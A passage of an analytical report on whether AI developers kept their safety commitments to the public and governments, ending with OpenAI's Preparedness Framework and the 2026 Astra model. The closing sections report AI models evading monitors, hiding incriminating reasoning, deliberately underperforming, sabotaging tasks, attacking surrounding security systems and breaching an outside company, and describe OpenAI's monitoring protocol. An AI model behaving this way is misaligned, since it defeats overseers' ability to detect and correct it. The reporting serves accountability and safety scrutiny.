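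Sam Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and praised the choice of assessors but argued that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a separate accord with the White House and did not mention the earlier pledge. An evaluator with employee-level access can follow an unexpected lead without the permission that one with an agreed scope may need. Still, a pilot is a reasonable way to start giving outsiders access to OpenAI's most sensitive systems, and the company may widen the scope later.

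More access for evaluators will not by itself make a company delay a release. OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users even though some people inside the company disliked it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in development decisions.

### Outcome

OpenAI complied with the wording of its promise to test models before release. It tested both GPT-4o and o3 internally and with outside experts, and it had never promised a minimum testing time. The promise did little to ensure the tests were thorough, because a company could keep it with a testing period of almost any length.

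Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept its commitment, made after the GPT-4o launch, to allow more time for testing in future without knowing when its preparedness team received each later model. The Financial Times report suggests that OpenAI did not keep it, but does not separate that team's time from everyone else's. Outsiders also cannot check whether OpenAI kept its promise to let testers' concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, because they would need to know which launches it had stopped or allowed and what its testers had said.

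Anthropic **kept** its September 2026 pledge of stronger outside assessment about a month after making it, although its redactions reduced the benefit to the public. OpenAI has so far **narrowed or reinterpreted** Altman's pledge of employee-level access by offering limited access. That verdict would change if the pilots led to the access he described.

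## Promises made to governments

Most of the promises in the earlier episodes were public statements that a company could reinterpret on its own. Between July 2023 and May 2024, the leading developers also made promises to governments at the White House, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and at a summit in Seoul. None of these promises was legally binding, but a government can ask a company whether it kept them and can pass a law if it is not satisfied with the answer.

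### The White House commitments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted the eight commitments listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find faults, and to work toward sharing information about dangers with governments and each other. They agreed to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to reward outsiders who reported faults. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models, prioritise research on risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

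The commitment to publish reports is the easiest to check. The companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope", covering safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial tests. They set no deadline for these reports.

The phrase "within scope" limited commitments about particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time meant stronger than GPT-4 or Claude 2. Under a literal reading, a company that always released the second-best model would never have to report on its models. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold for them to the company's own most powerful model.

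Competition partly closes this gap, because a company that advertises a model as the best available can hardly claim later that the commitments didn't cover it. Companies can use the exclusion more easily for less capable models. In 2025 OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That was a fair reading of the White House text, since OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many tests.

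A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. OpenAI's rewards for finding bugs did not cover faults in its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta had reward schemes that met the commitment's wording but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the language was so vague that even a scheme with many exclusions arguably complied. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the commitments. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

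### The audit of sixteen signatories

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check. It scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The team broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and gave every company a yes or a no on each. Two researchers each judged all 480 cases independently, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

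OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83.3%. Anthropic scored 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, and Amazon and Meta 66.7% each. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%, but it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3%, though the abstract of the final version gives 54%.

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and no other company scored above 60%. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspected that the commitments suited the original signatories' business practices better. If they are right, the high scores are weak evidence that signing changed what those companies did.

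Scores also varied widely between commitments. The companies averaged 92.2% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models received full credit. They averaged 34.4% on rewards for reporting faults and only 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9% for model weights, but that average is impossible with eleven companies at zero and none above 66.7%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly.

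The audit relied on public disclosures, so it can miss compliance that a company keeps secret. Apart from the commitment on reports, the companies had not promised to publish proof of compliance, and they have good reasons to keep security details from thieves. A company with excellent but secret protection for its model weights would score zero, the same as a company with no protection. Some zeros went to companies that barely develop models and had few weights to protect.

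The audit can miss breaches too. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even when a company's other conduct contradicted it. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. They also excluded leaks and press reports, so staff accounts of GPT-4o's rushed testing could not lower OpenAI's score. OpenAI scored 83% because it published adequate evidence on 25 of 30 points. Anthropic did so on 24, and the one-point difference is weak evidence that OpenAI behaved more carefully.

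### Early access for government testers

A government that tests models itself depends less on what companies choose to publish. In June 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). That November he hosted the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and launched the UK AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute) to test models.

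Sunak announced at the summit that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies had agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before the public could use them. The companies were Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

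The official text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), promised much less. The participants acknowledged that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and expressed a "shared ambition" to work together. The text does not oblige any company to hand over a model before release. It also gives each government a role in evaluating models "developed within their countries", and most of the eight companies developed theirs in the United States.

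The difference between the speech and the text mattered within months. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, Politico reported in spring 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access to models before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a pre-deployment test by the institute. Its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", although he said Anthropic was working with the institute on how to do it. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every jurisdiction and said their main relationship was with the American institute.

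Clegg's position fits the official text fairly well, though it is hard to reconcile with Sunak's speech. But neither he nor Clark denied that there had been an agreement, which a company that believed it had promised nothing could easily have done.

Politico's account may also have been wrong about which companies had shared models. People at the AI Security Institute and at one of the companies reportedly said in private that Google DeepMind was not the only one to have done so, but that they could not discuss unreleased models. This claim is second-hand and anonymous, so it deserves little weight, but such secrecy would also make a true denial hard to publish. In the institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), its chair wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies, but did not name the model or its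 developer.

In May 2024, a committee of British MPs said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the AI Safety Institute could not get access to unreleased models. It asked the government to confirm which models the institute had tested, Computer Weekly reported. The MPs treated early access as a voluntary commitment the companies had made at Bletchley.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave the UK AI Safety Institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. By November the institute had tested 16 models in a year, including one from OpenAI, according to Hersey's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (2024). The institute also tests models that are already public, so the total doesn't show how many it received early. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic was withholding from the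 public because of the model's hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Anthropic therefore came closer to keeping Sunak's version of the promise as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic also stood to gain, because a respected government laboratory could confirm the company's claims about a model that few outsiders could use.

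### The frameworks promised in Seoul

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI, and companies from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the published text.

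Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If no safeguard could do so, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This was an if-then commitment, but each company could choose its own thresholds, and one that set them very high might never have to act on it.

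At least nine of the sixteen companies met the deadline, which fell at the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. Several others, including Mistral AI, missed it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published detailed frameworks, as METR's *Common Elements* noted in an early edition, so the deadline required little of them and more of the other thirteen. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published in the first ten days of February, so the deadline probably affected what they did.

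xAI published a draft as the summit opened. The draft applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing, so it placed no restriction on anything xAI was about to sell. xAI said it would release a revised version within three months, but 10 May passed without one. The final framework appeared on 20 August 2025, six months after the Seoul deadline and about six weeks after xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time.

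The final version of xAI's framework included numerical limits, which many frameworks lack. On a test of whether a model lies under pressure, xAI would accept a lying rate below 50%. Outsiders can check this limit, but it permits a model to lie almost half the time on the test.

Google DeepMind issued its first framework on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and called it exploratory. It set capability thresholds for autonomy, biological weapons, hacking and AI research. The second version, in February 2025, was more demanding in some ways. It recommended a level of security against theft for each threshold, described a procedure for approving safeguards before general release, and addressed the danger that a model might deceive its overseers. A third version, in September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some uses of models inside the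 company.

But the second version of Google's framework also said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A reasonable argument for this clause is that if several companies have equally dangerous models, expensive security at one of them does little for the public, because a thief can steal from another. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they explain their reasons publicly, which Google did, but it contains no exception for what rivals do. Its commitment not to deploy an intolerably dangerous model matters most when a rival is about to deploy one.

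Many of the frameworks were also too vague to enforce. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers and concluded that their wording made it hard to predict a company's decisions or determine whether it had kept its commitments. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. At least one developer had already adopted each of these practices, so the difficulty of the subject cannot fully explain the low scores.

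### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". That description put it ahead of the industry, so it almost certainly fell within the White House commitments (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google had also agreed in Seoul to report its models' capabilities publicly and to explain how outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing risks.

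Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental". She said Google released such versions in a limited way to collect feedback and would publish a model card when the model went into full production. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users and written on X that it wanted to get the model to more people "asap", according to TIME.

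Google had already used the "experimental" label in 2023 to justify a weaker review of Bard. The label makes sense for a trial with a few thousand volunteers, because the company can warn them and withdraw their access. It seems to change little for a free product with far more users.

The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after release. Its section on safety tests was brief, and one governance expert called the card "meager". On 28 April, when people had been using the model for 34 days, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google had found "significant" improvements in areas including hacking, but none that it considered dangerous yet. The delay therefore probably did no direct harm, but nobody outside Google could have known that in March.

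Google also would not say at first whether any government had tested the model. The April document mentioned outside testers without naming them. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter published by PauseAI, a campaign group. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the testers of every release and say when each tested it.

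Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It named three of the other testers, including Apollo Research. It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK institute only after release. This admission was more serious than the late model card, because a year earlier Politico had credited only Google DeepMind with giving the institute early access, and because a government that receives a model after release can no longer influence the decision to release it.

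Google can reasonably argue that it kept to the wording of its commitments, because it did publish a report and neither the White House text nor the Seoul text requires one on the day of release. However, the reports were supposed to tell users about a model's limitations and the tests of its "fitness for deployment", and users need that information when they start using the model.

Other companies behaved similarly that year. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch, the same delay as Google's. Nolan wrote that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and fastest had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. In 2025, a company that published late also had less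 reason to fear a new federal law than it would have had in 2023, because the Trump administration had promised lighter regulation.

### From promises to legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

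The law gives the reporting promise a deadline and a penalty, which it previously lacked. A company could now be fined for publishing a model card 22 days late. Calling a model "experimental" might still offer some protection, because the law does not count sharing a model as deployment if the main purpose is for others to help develop or evaluate it. Google would have struggled to claim that exception for a release to hundreds of millions of free users. The maximum fine is small for companies of this size, so the law's effect may depend more on embarrassment and the risk of being caught in a false statement.

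New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It imposes broadly similar duties, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary but gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

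The new laws may also weaken the old promises. The White House signatories intended their commitments to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company could now argue that its promise to publish reports has expired and that it need only do what the law requires. No statute required companies to give British testers early access when Google withheld Gemini 2.5 Pro. British officials had expected legislation in 2024, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

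OpenAI responded to the laws with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026. The document serves as OpenAI's safety framework under the California law and as the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU code. It covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if, for example, a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

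The document makes several earlier promises more specific. OpenAI names the two subsidiaries responsible for compliance in the United States and the EU. It promises to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days, so an unannounced material edit would be a breach. Every six months, it will consider whether the report on each of its most capable models needs updating, though it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

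In other places, OpenAI's document commits the company to less than the Seoul text did. If a model's remaining risks are too high, OpenAI will not deploy it until the company has added enough safeguards, whereas the signatories in Seoul had promised to stop development as well. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek the views of outside experts, and describes its thresholds for manipulation and most of those for loss of control as exploratory.

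OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it says includes practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). California requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the Act, and OpenAI has designated the new document for that purpose, so promises that appear only in the older one could be harder to enforce in court. A more charitable explanation for keeping both documents is that regulators in two jurisdictions need a stable document in their own terms, while OpenAI's internal rules have to change with its research.

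Findings on compliance are still scarce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the two disagreed over how to read a passage in the framework. A legal duty to follow one's own rules is only as strict as those rules, so vague wording can protect a company from legal enforcement as well as from criticism.

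### Outcome

Most of the White House commitments cannot be checked. Wang and colleagues determined what the companies disclosed, but for promises such as protecting model weights, those disclosures are too limited to show what the companies did. The promise to publish reports is an exception. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model, which was late if a report on a model's fitness for release should be available at release. On the most literal reading, the promise sets no date, so Google kept it.

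Compliance with the Bletchley promise cannot be checked because no text of the agreement is public. If Sunak described the agreement accurately, Google broke it with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic probably broke it with Claude 3.

At least nine of the sixteen Seoul signatories **kept** the promise to publish a safety framework on time. xAI **kept it late**, because its earlier draft covered none of its current models and so did not meet the requirement. Signatories that missed the deadline and published nothing **broke** it. The signatories also promised not to deploy a model whose risks they could not control. Google **narrowed or reinterpreted** that promise by making its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do.

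## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The Preparedness Framework, the older of OpenAI's two frameworks, sets out the company's rules on when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI published it in December 2023, a year into the chatbot race, and described it as one way to meet its White House commitments. The company rewrote the rules in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested for the first time that a model might have reached the level at which development had to stop.

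### The 2023 procedure

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to tracking four kinds of catastrophic risk: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and "model autonomy", which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. Each risk was rated low, medium, high or critical. In hacking, a "medium" model might halve the time skilled attackers need for key tasks. A "high" model could find flaws in well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. A "critical" model could do this for all software, or could plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

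OpenAI would score each model with and without safeguards, which could include restricting access to trusted users. The score without safeguards was based partly on tests of copies fine-tuned for a particular misuse, and it determined how well the company had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that score was "high" or below, though work to make the model safer could continue above "high". OpenAI promised to repeat the tests throughout training, including whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

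A Preparedness team ran the tests and reported every month to a Safety Advisory Group, to OpenAI's leaders and to the board. The advisory group, whose members OpenAI's leaders appointed, recommended what to do, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designated decided. He could also act without waiting for the group. The person most exposed to competitive pressure therefore decided whether a model had crossed a limit. Only the board could overrule him, and several directors had left the previous month after their attempt to dismiss him failed.

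OpenAI also described a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, the Preparedness team forecasts that a model will reach critical hacking ability within six months, when its training ends. The company stops training the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "high", and outside auditors confirm the result, if OpenAI can find qualified ones.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the document in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and said it exceeded his expectations. But he thought it was vague in several places and set the critical thresholds too high. He also warned that it would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit and did not game the measurements.

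### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version (2023) on 15 April 2025. In the table, a change "lowers" the bar if it requires less of OpenAI than the first version did.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect on the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High and Critical | Clarifies |
| Release | Risk of "medium" or below with safeguards | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Moves, and is less definite |
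| Further development | Risk of "high" or below with safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Moves |
| Persuasion | Tracked, with limits | Outside the framework | Lowers |
| Self-copying | Critical if the model can survive in the wild | Research topic with no threshold | Lowers |
| Critical hacking ability | Includes unknown flaws in all software | Includes unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems | Raises |
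| Critical biological ability | Includes helping anyone make a known weapon | No longer includes this | Lowers |
| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Lowers |
| Fine-tuned copies | Tested for each kind of misuse | Tested where expected access warrants it | Lowers |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results | Outside tests if OpenAI sees a need and they are feasible | Lowers |
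| Safety drills | Recommended at least yearly | Given lower priority | Lowers |
| Misaligned models | One requirement, at critical | Safeguards for large-scale internal use from High hacking ability | Raises |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | Competitor clause | Lowers |

OpenAI wrote that it removed "low" and "medium" because those levels were "not operationally involved" in its work. This is a strange description of "medium", which had been the highest risk level at which OpenAI would release a model. OpenAI had restated that limit as current policy only two months earlier, in an update for the Paris summit.

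OpenAI had a better reason for changing how it judged safeguards. It called rerunning ability tests on a model with safeguards a flawed approach, and promised to examine how well each safeguard worked. A model that refuses every question in a test may still answer an attacker who finds the right wording, so a low score can be misleading. But the new standard is hard for outsiders to apply. Zach Stein-Perlman, the independent researcher who had criticised the White House commitments, argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that "sufficiently minimizing" a risk would be the right standard for any dangerous ability, so the phrase told readers very little about the ability in question.

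OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked risks because it did not meet the new criteria. The harm had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said OpenAI would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. One criticism in Fortune (2025) was that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. Fortune also noted that persuasive ability isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers had found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories. That is a reason to measure the harm carefully, but a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, which the 2023 version rated critical, would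 not reach any threshold in the new one.

The change to self-copying had a similar effect. OpenAI judged that it did not yet understand well enough how a self-copying model would cause severe harm to set a threshold, and promised more research. Uncertainty about a danger is usually a reason to keep a provisional limit. OpenAI also changed its biology threshold, but left this out of its list of key changes. Under the 2023 framework, a model that enabled anyone to make a known weapon counted as Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the risk. From April 2025, such a model counted only as High.

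OpenAI relied more on automated tests to keep pace with its releases, and kept expert "deep dives" to check the results. The Decoder pointed out that the revision followed reports of shortened safety tests. The new text covered every frontier model planned for release, as well as important agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) used only inside the company. It covered small updates only if they unexpectedly increased a model's abilities. OpenAI can't know whether an update has done this without some testing, a circularity that METR acknowledged in its own definition of an incremental model.

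The Financial Times found that OpenAI had fine-tuned only older models to test for misuse. OpenAI answered that no standard required more, but its own 2023 framework promised tests on fine-tuned copies. Four days after the report, and one day before releasing o3, OpenAI published a revised framework that replaced this promise with tests suited to the access users would have. It gave the release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune. The new approach is reasonable for a model that outsiders can't retrain, though someone who stole the model could retrain it.

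Some changes made the framework stricter. Stein-Perlman welcomed the attention to misaligned models (those that pursue something their developers did not intend) during internal use, which the old version had covered in one sentence. But he noted that only hacking ability triggered the safeguards for this. In another copy of his post, he added that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical abilities. Under the framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, and it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

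### The competitor clause

The 2025 version contained a competitor clause, which allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Anthropic had an equivalent clause. OpenAI has to meet four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done.
- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
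- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support this.

OpenAI reasoned that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is partly right, because attackers would use the unprotected model. Safeguards also block some legitimate work. Critics in Fortune's article, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, objected to the clause.

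The condition about overall risk becomes easier to meet once attackers have a dangerous model, because a second adds less danger than the first did. The fourth condition sets a minimum, but the least careful rival determines how high it is. The requirement to acknowledge a change publicly is the most useful of the four, because it would let customers and regulators object.

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards in an ordinary decision, which OpenAI would not have to announce as an adjustment.

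OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. The release of its first Critical model in 2026 would have been an obvious occasion to do so, but none of its four main posts about that model mention the clause. The clause requires OpenAI to disclose its use, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not formally invoked it. It is much weaker evidence that rivals had no influence on OpenAI's standards.

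### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that it treated as High in hacking ability. The same month, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI denied a violation, arguing that it needed these safeguards only if a model with High hacking ability could also act by itself for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability.

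The framework's wording gives some support to both sides, but the Midas Project's reading is more natural. OpenAI listed protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" among its safeguards for High hacking ability, with no condition about autonomy. The neighbouring description of the risk mentions long-range autonomy, but as something that would make hacking ability more dangerous. Elsewhere, OpenAI wrote that it would require a report on misalignment safeguards for a model with High ability in any tracked category.

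However, the disputed item concerned use inside OpenAI, while the separate item on external release concerned misuse by customers. Even on the stricter reading, outsiders could not establish that OpenAI had broken this rule without knowing how widely it used the model internally and with what protection. If OpenAI intended autonomy to be a condition, it should have said so in the list of required safeguards.

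### August 2026: the first possible Critical model

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached an outside company's systems. OpenAI then paused some training of its newest models for two weeks while it improved security and monitoring. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful actions, and included some training of Astra, a model that had not been involved in the breach. The framework did not trigger the pause, because OpenAI had not yet found that any model might be Critical.

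That finding came on the night of 6 August. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent.

Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote "Proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, suggested that this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of what its own model could do, but asked whether the caution had come too late. OpenAI had based its conclusion on tests from the previous few days, whereas in the imaginary case of 2023 it had six months' warning.

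The April 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached Critical, and to add safeguards to one it only forecast would reach that level. OpenAI treated Astra as a possible Critical model, so it could continue the work that met its new requirements. This reading fits the wording, but it makes the duty to stop depend on how quickly OpenAI reaches a conclusion, since Astra had much the same abilities in early August as when OpenAI confirmed the finding.

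### The suspended run and the cost of monitoring

On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. A significant number of other jobs remained paused until they met the new security standard. Smaller-scale training continued, partly to gather evidence on whether the safeguards worked. The 2023 framework had explicitly allowed safety work to continue during a halt, but the 2025 version had no such exception.

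Under the new monitoring, detectors inspected the model's internal activity as it produced each token (a word or part of a word) and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was a false alarm, they were expected to pause the activity. The company required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. From 7 August, it also covered all other use of Astra with tools.

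OpenAI had monitored some of its work before, but not the model that caused the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what that model could do, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said the new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models, though this varied widely between jobs. Constantin's description of this as "a fifth of the machine" is too high, because the figure doesn't cover the company's other computing. If running the monitored models took 30% of a company's compute, for example, monitoring would add 6% of the total, which still matters to a company that calls compute its scarcest resource.

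OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite of the company's main security document. Pachocki told reporters that OpenAI felt great urgency to prepare for similar developments at other companies. His remark is consistent with competitive pressure, but he was also talking about defending the wider world against such models.

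### Designation and release

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting its new requirements in place. Four days later, in its post *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and declared the safeguards sufficient for release.

The designation itself seems cautious. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system, but the framework's definition refers to "many" critical systems. A company looking for a way around its rules could have argued that two examples were too few. The looser 2025 definition also made the designation easier to justify, because one part of the 2023 definition required the ability to break into all software, which no such tests could have shown.

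Whether OpenAI obeyed the order to halt is harder to judge. The company had to stop until it had "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, but the framework contained detailed safeguards only for High models. *Path to Astra* described two dangers, misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the model, and the measures against each. OpenAI could argue that this was the missing specification and that its requirements were ready before the large run resumed. The framework did not require OpenAI to publish the standard or have outsiders approve it. But OpenAI announced the standard in the same post in which it said it had met it, so outsiders had no chance to judge beforehand whether the standard was high enough.

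OpenAI had not updated the framework by then, although it had expected to do so before any model became Critical. This was a forecast rather than a promise, so OpenAI did not break a commitment. Still, readers in 2025 could reasonably have expected the company to settle the rules for such a model before it had one.

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations got it first, and paying users and developers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could initially use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this restriction would also prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

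The published evidence for the safeguards is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% would still have to get past other filters and monitors. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

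But Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, the monitors did not catch it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

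This answer doesn't fully meet the framework's requirement. If a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI has to show that they would still work, whether or not the model is inclined to undermine them. Good behaviour in other tests shows only the model's inclination. OpenAI may have met the requirement with its other layers of protection, but outsiders would need its full assessment of the safeguards to check.

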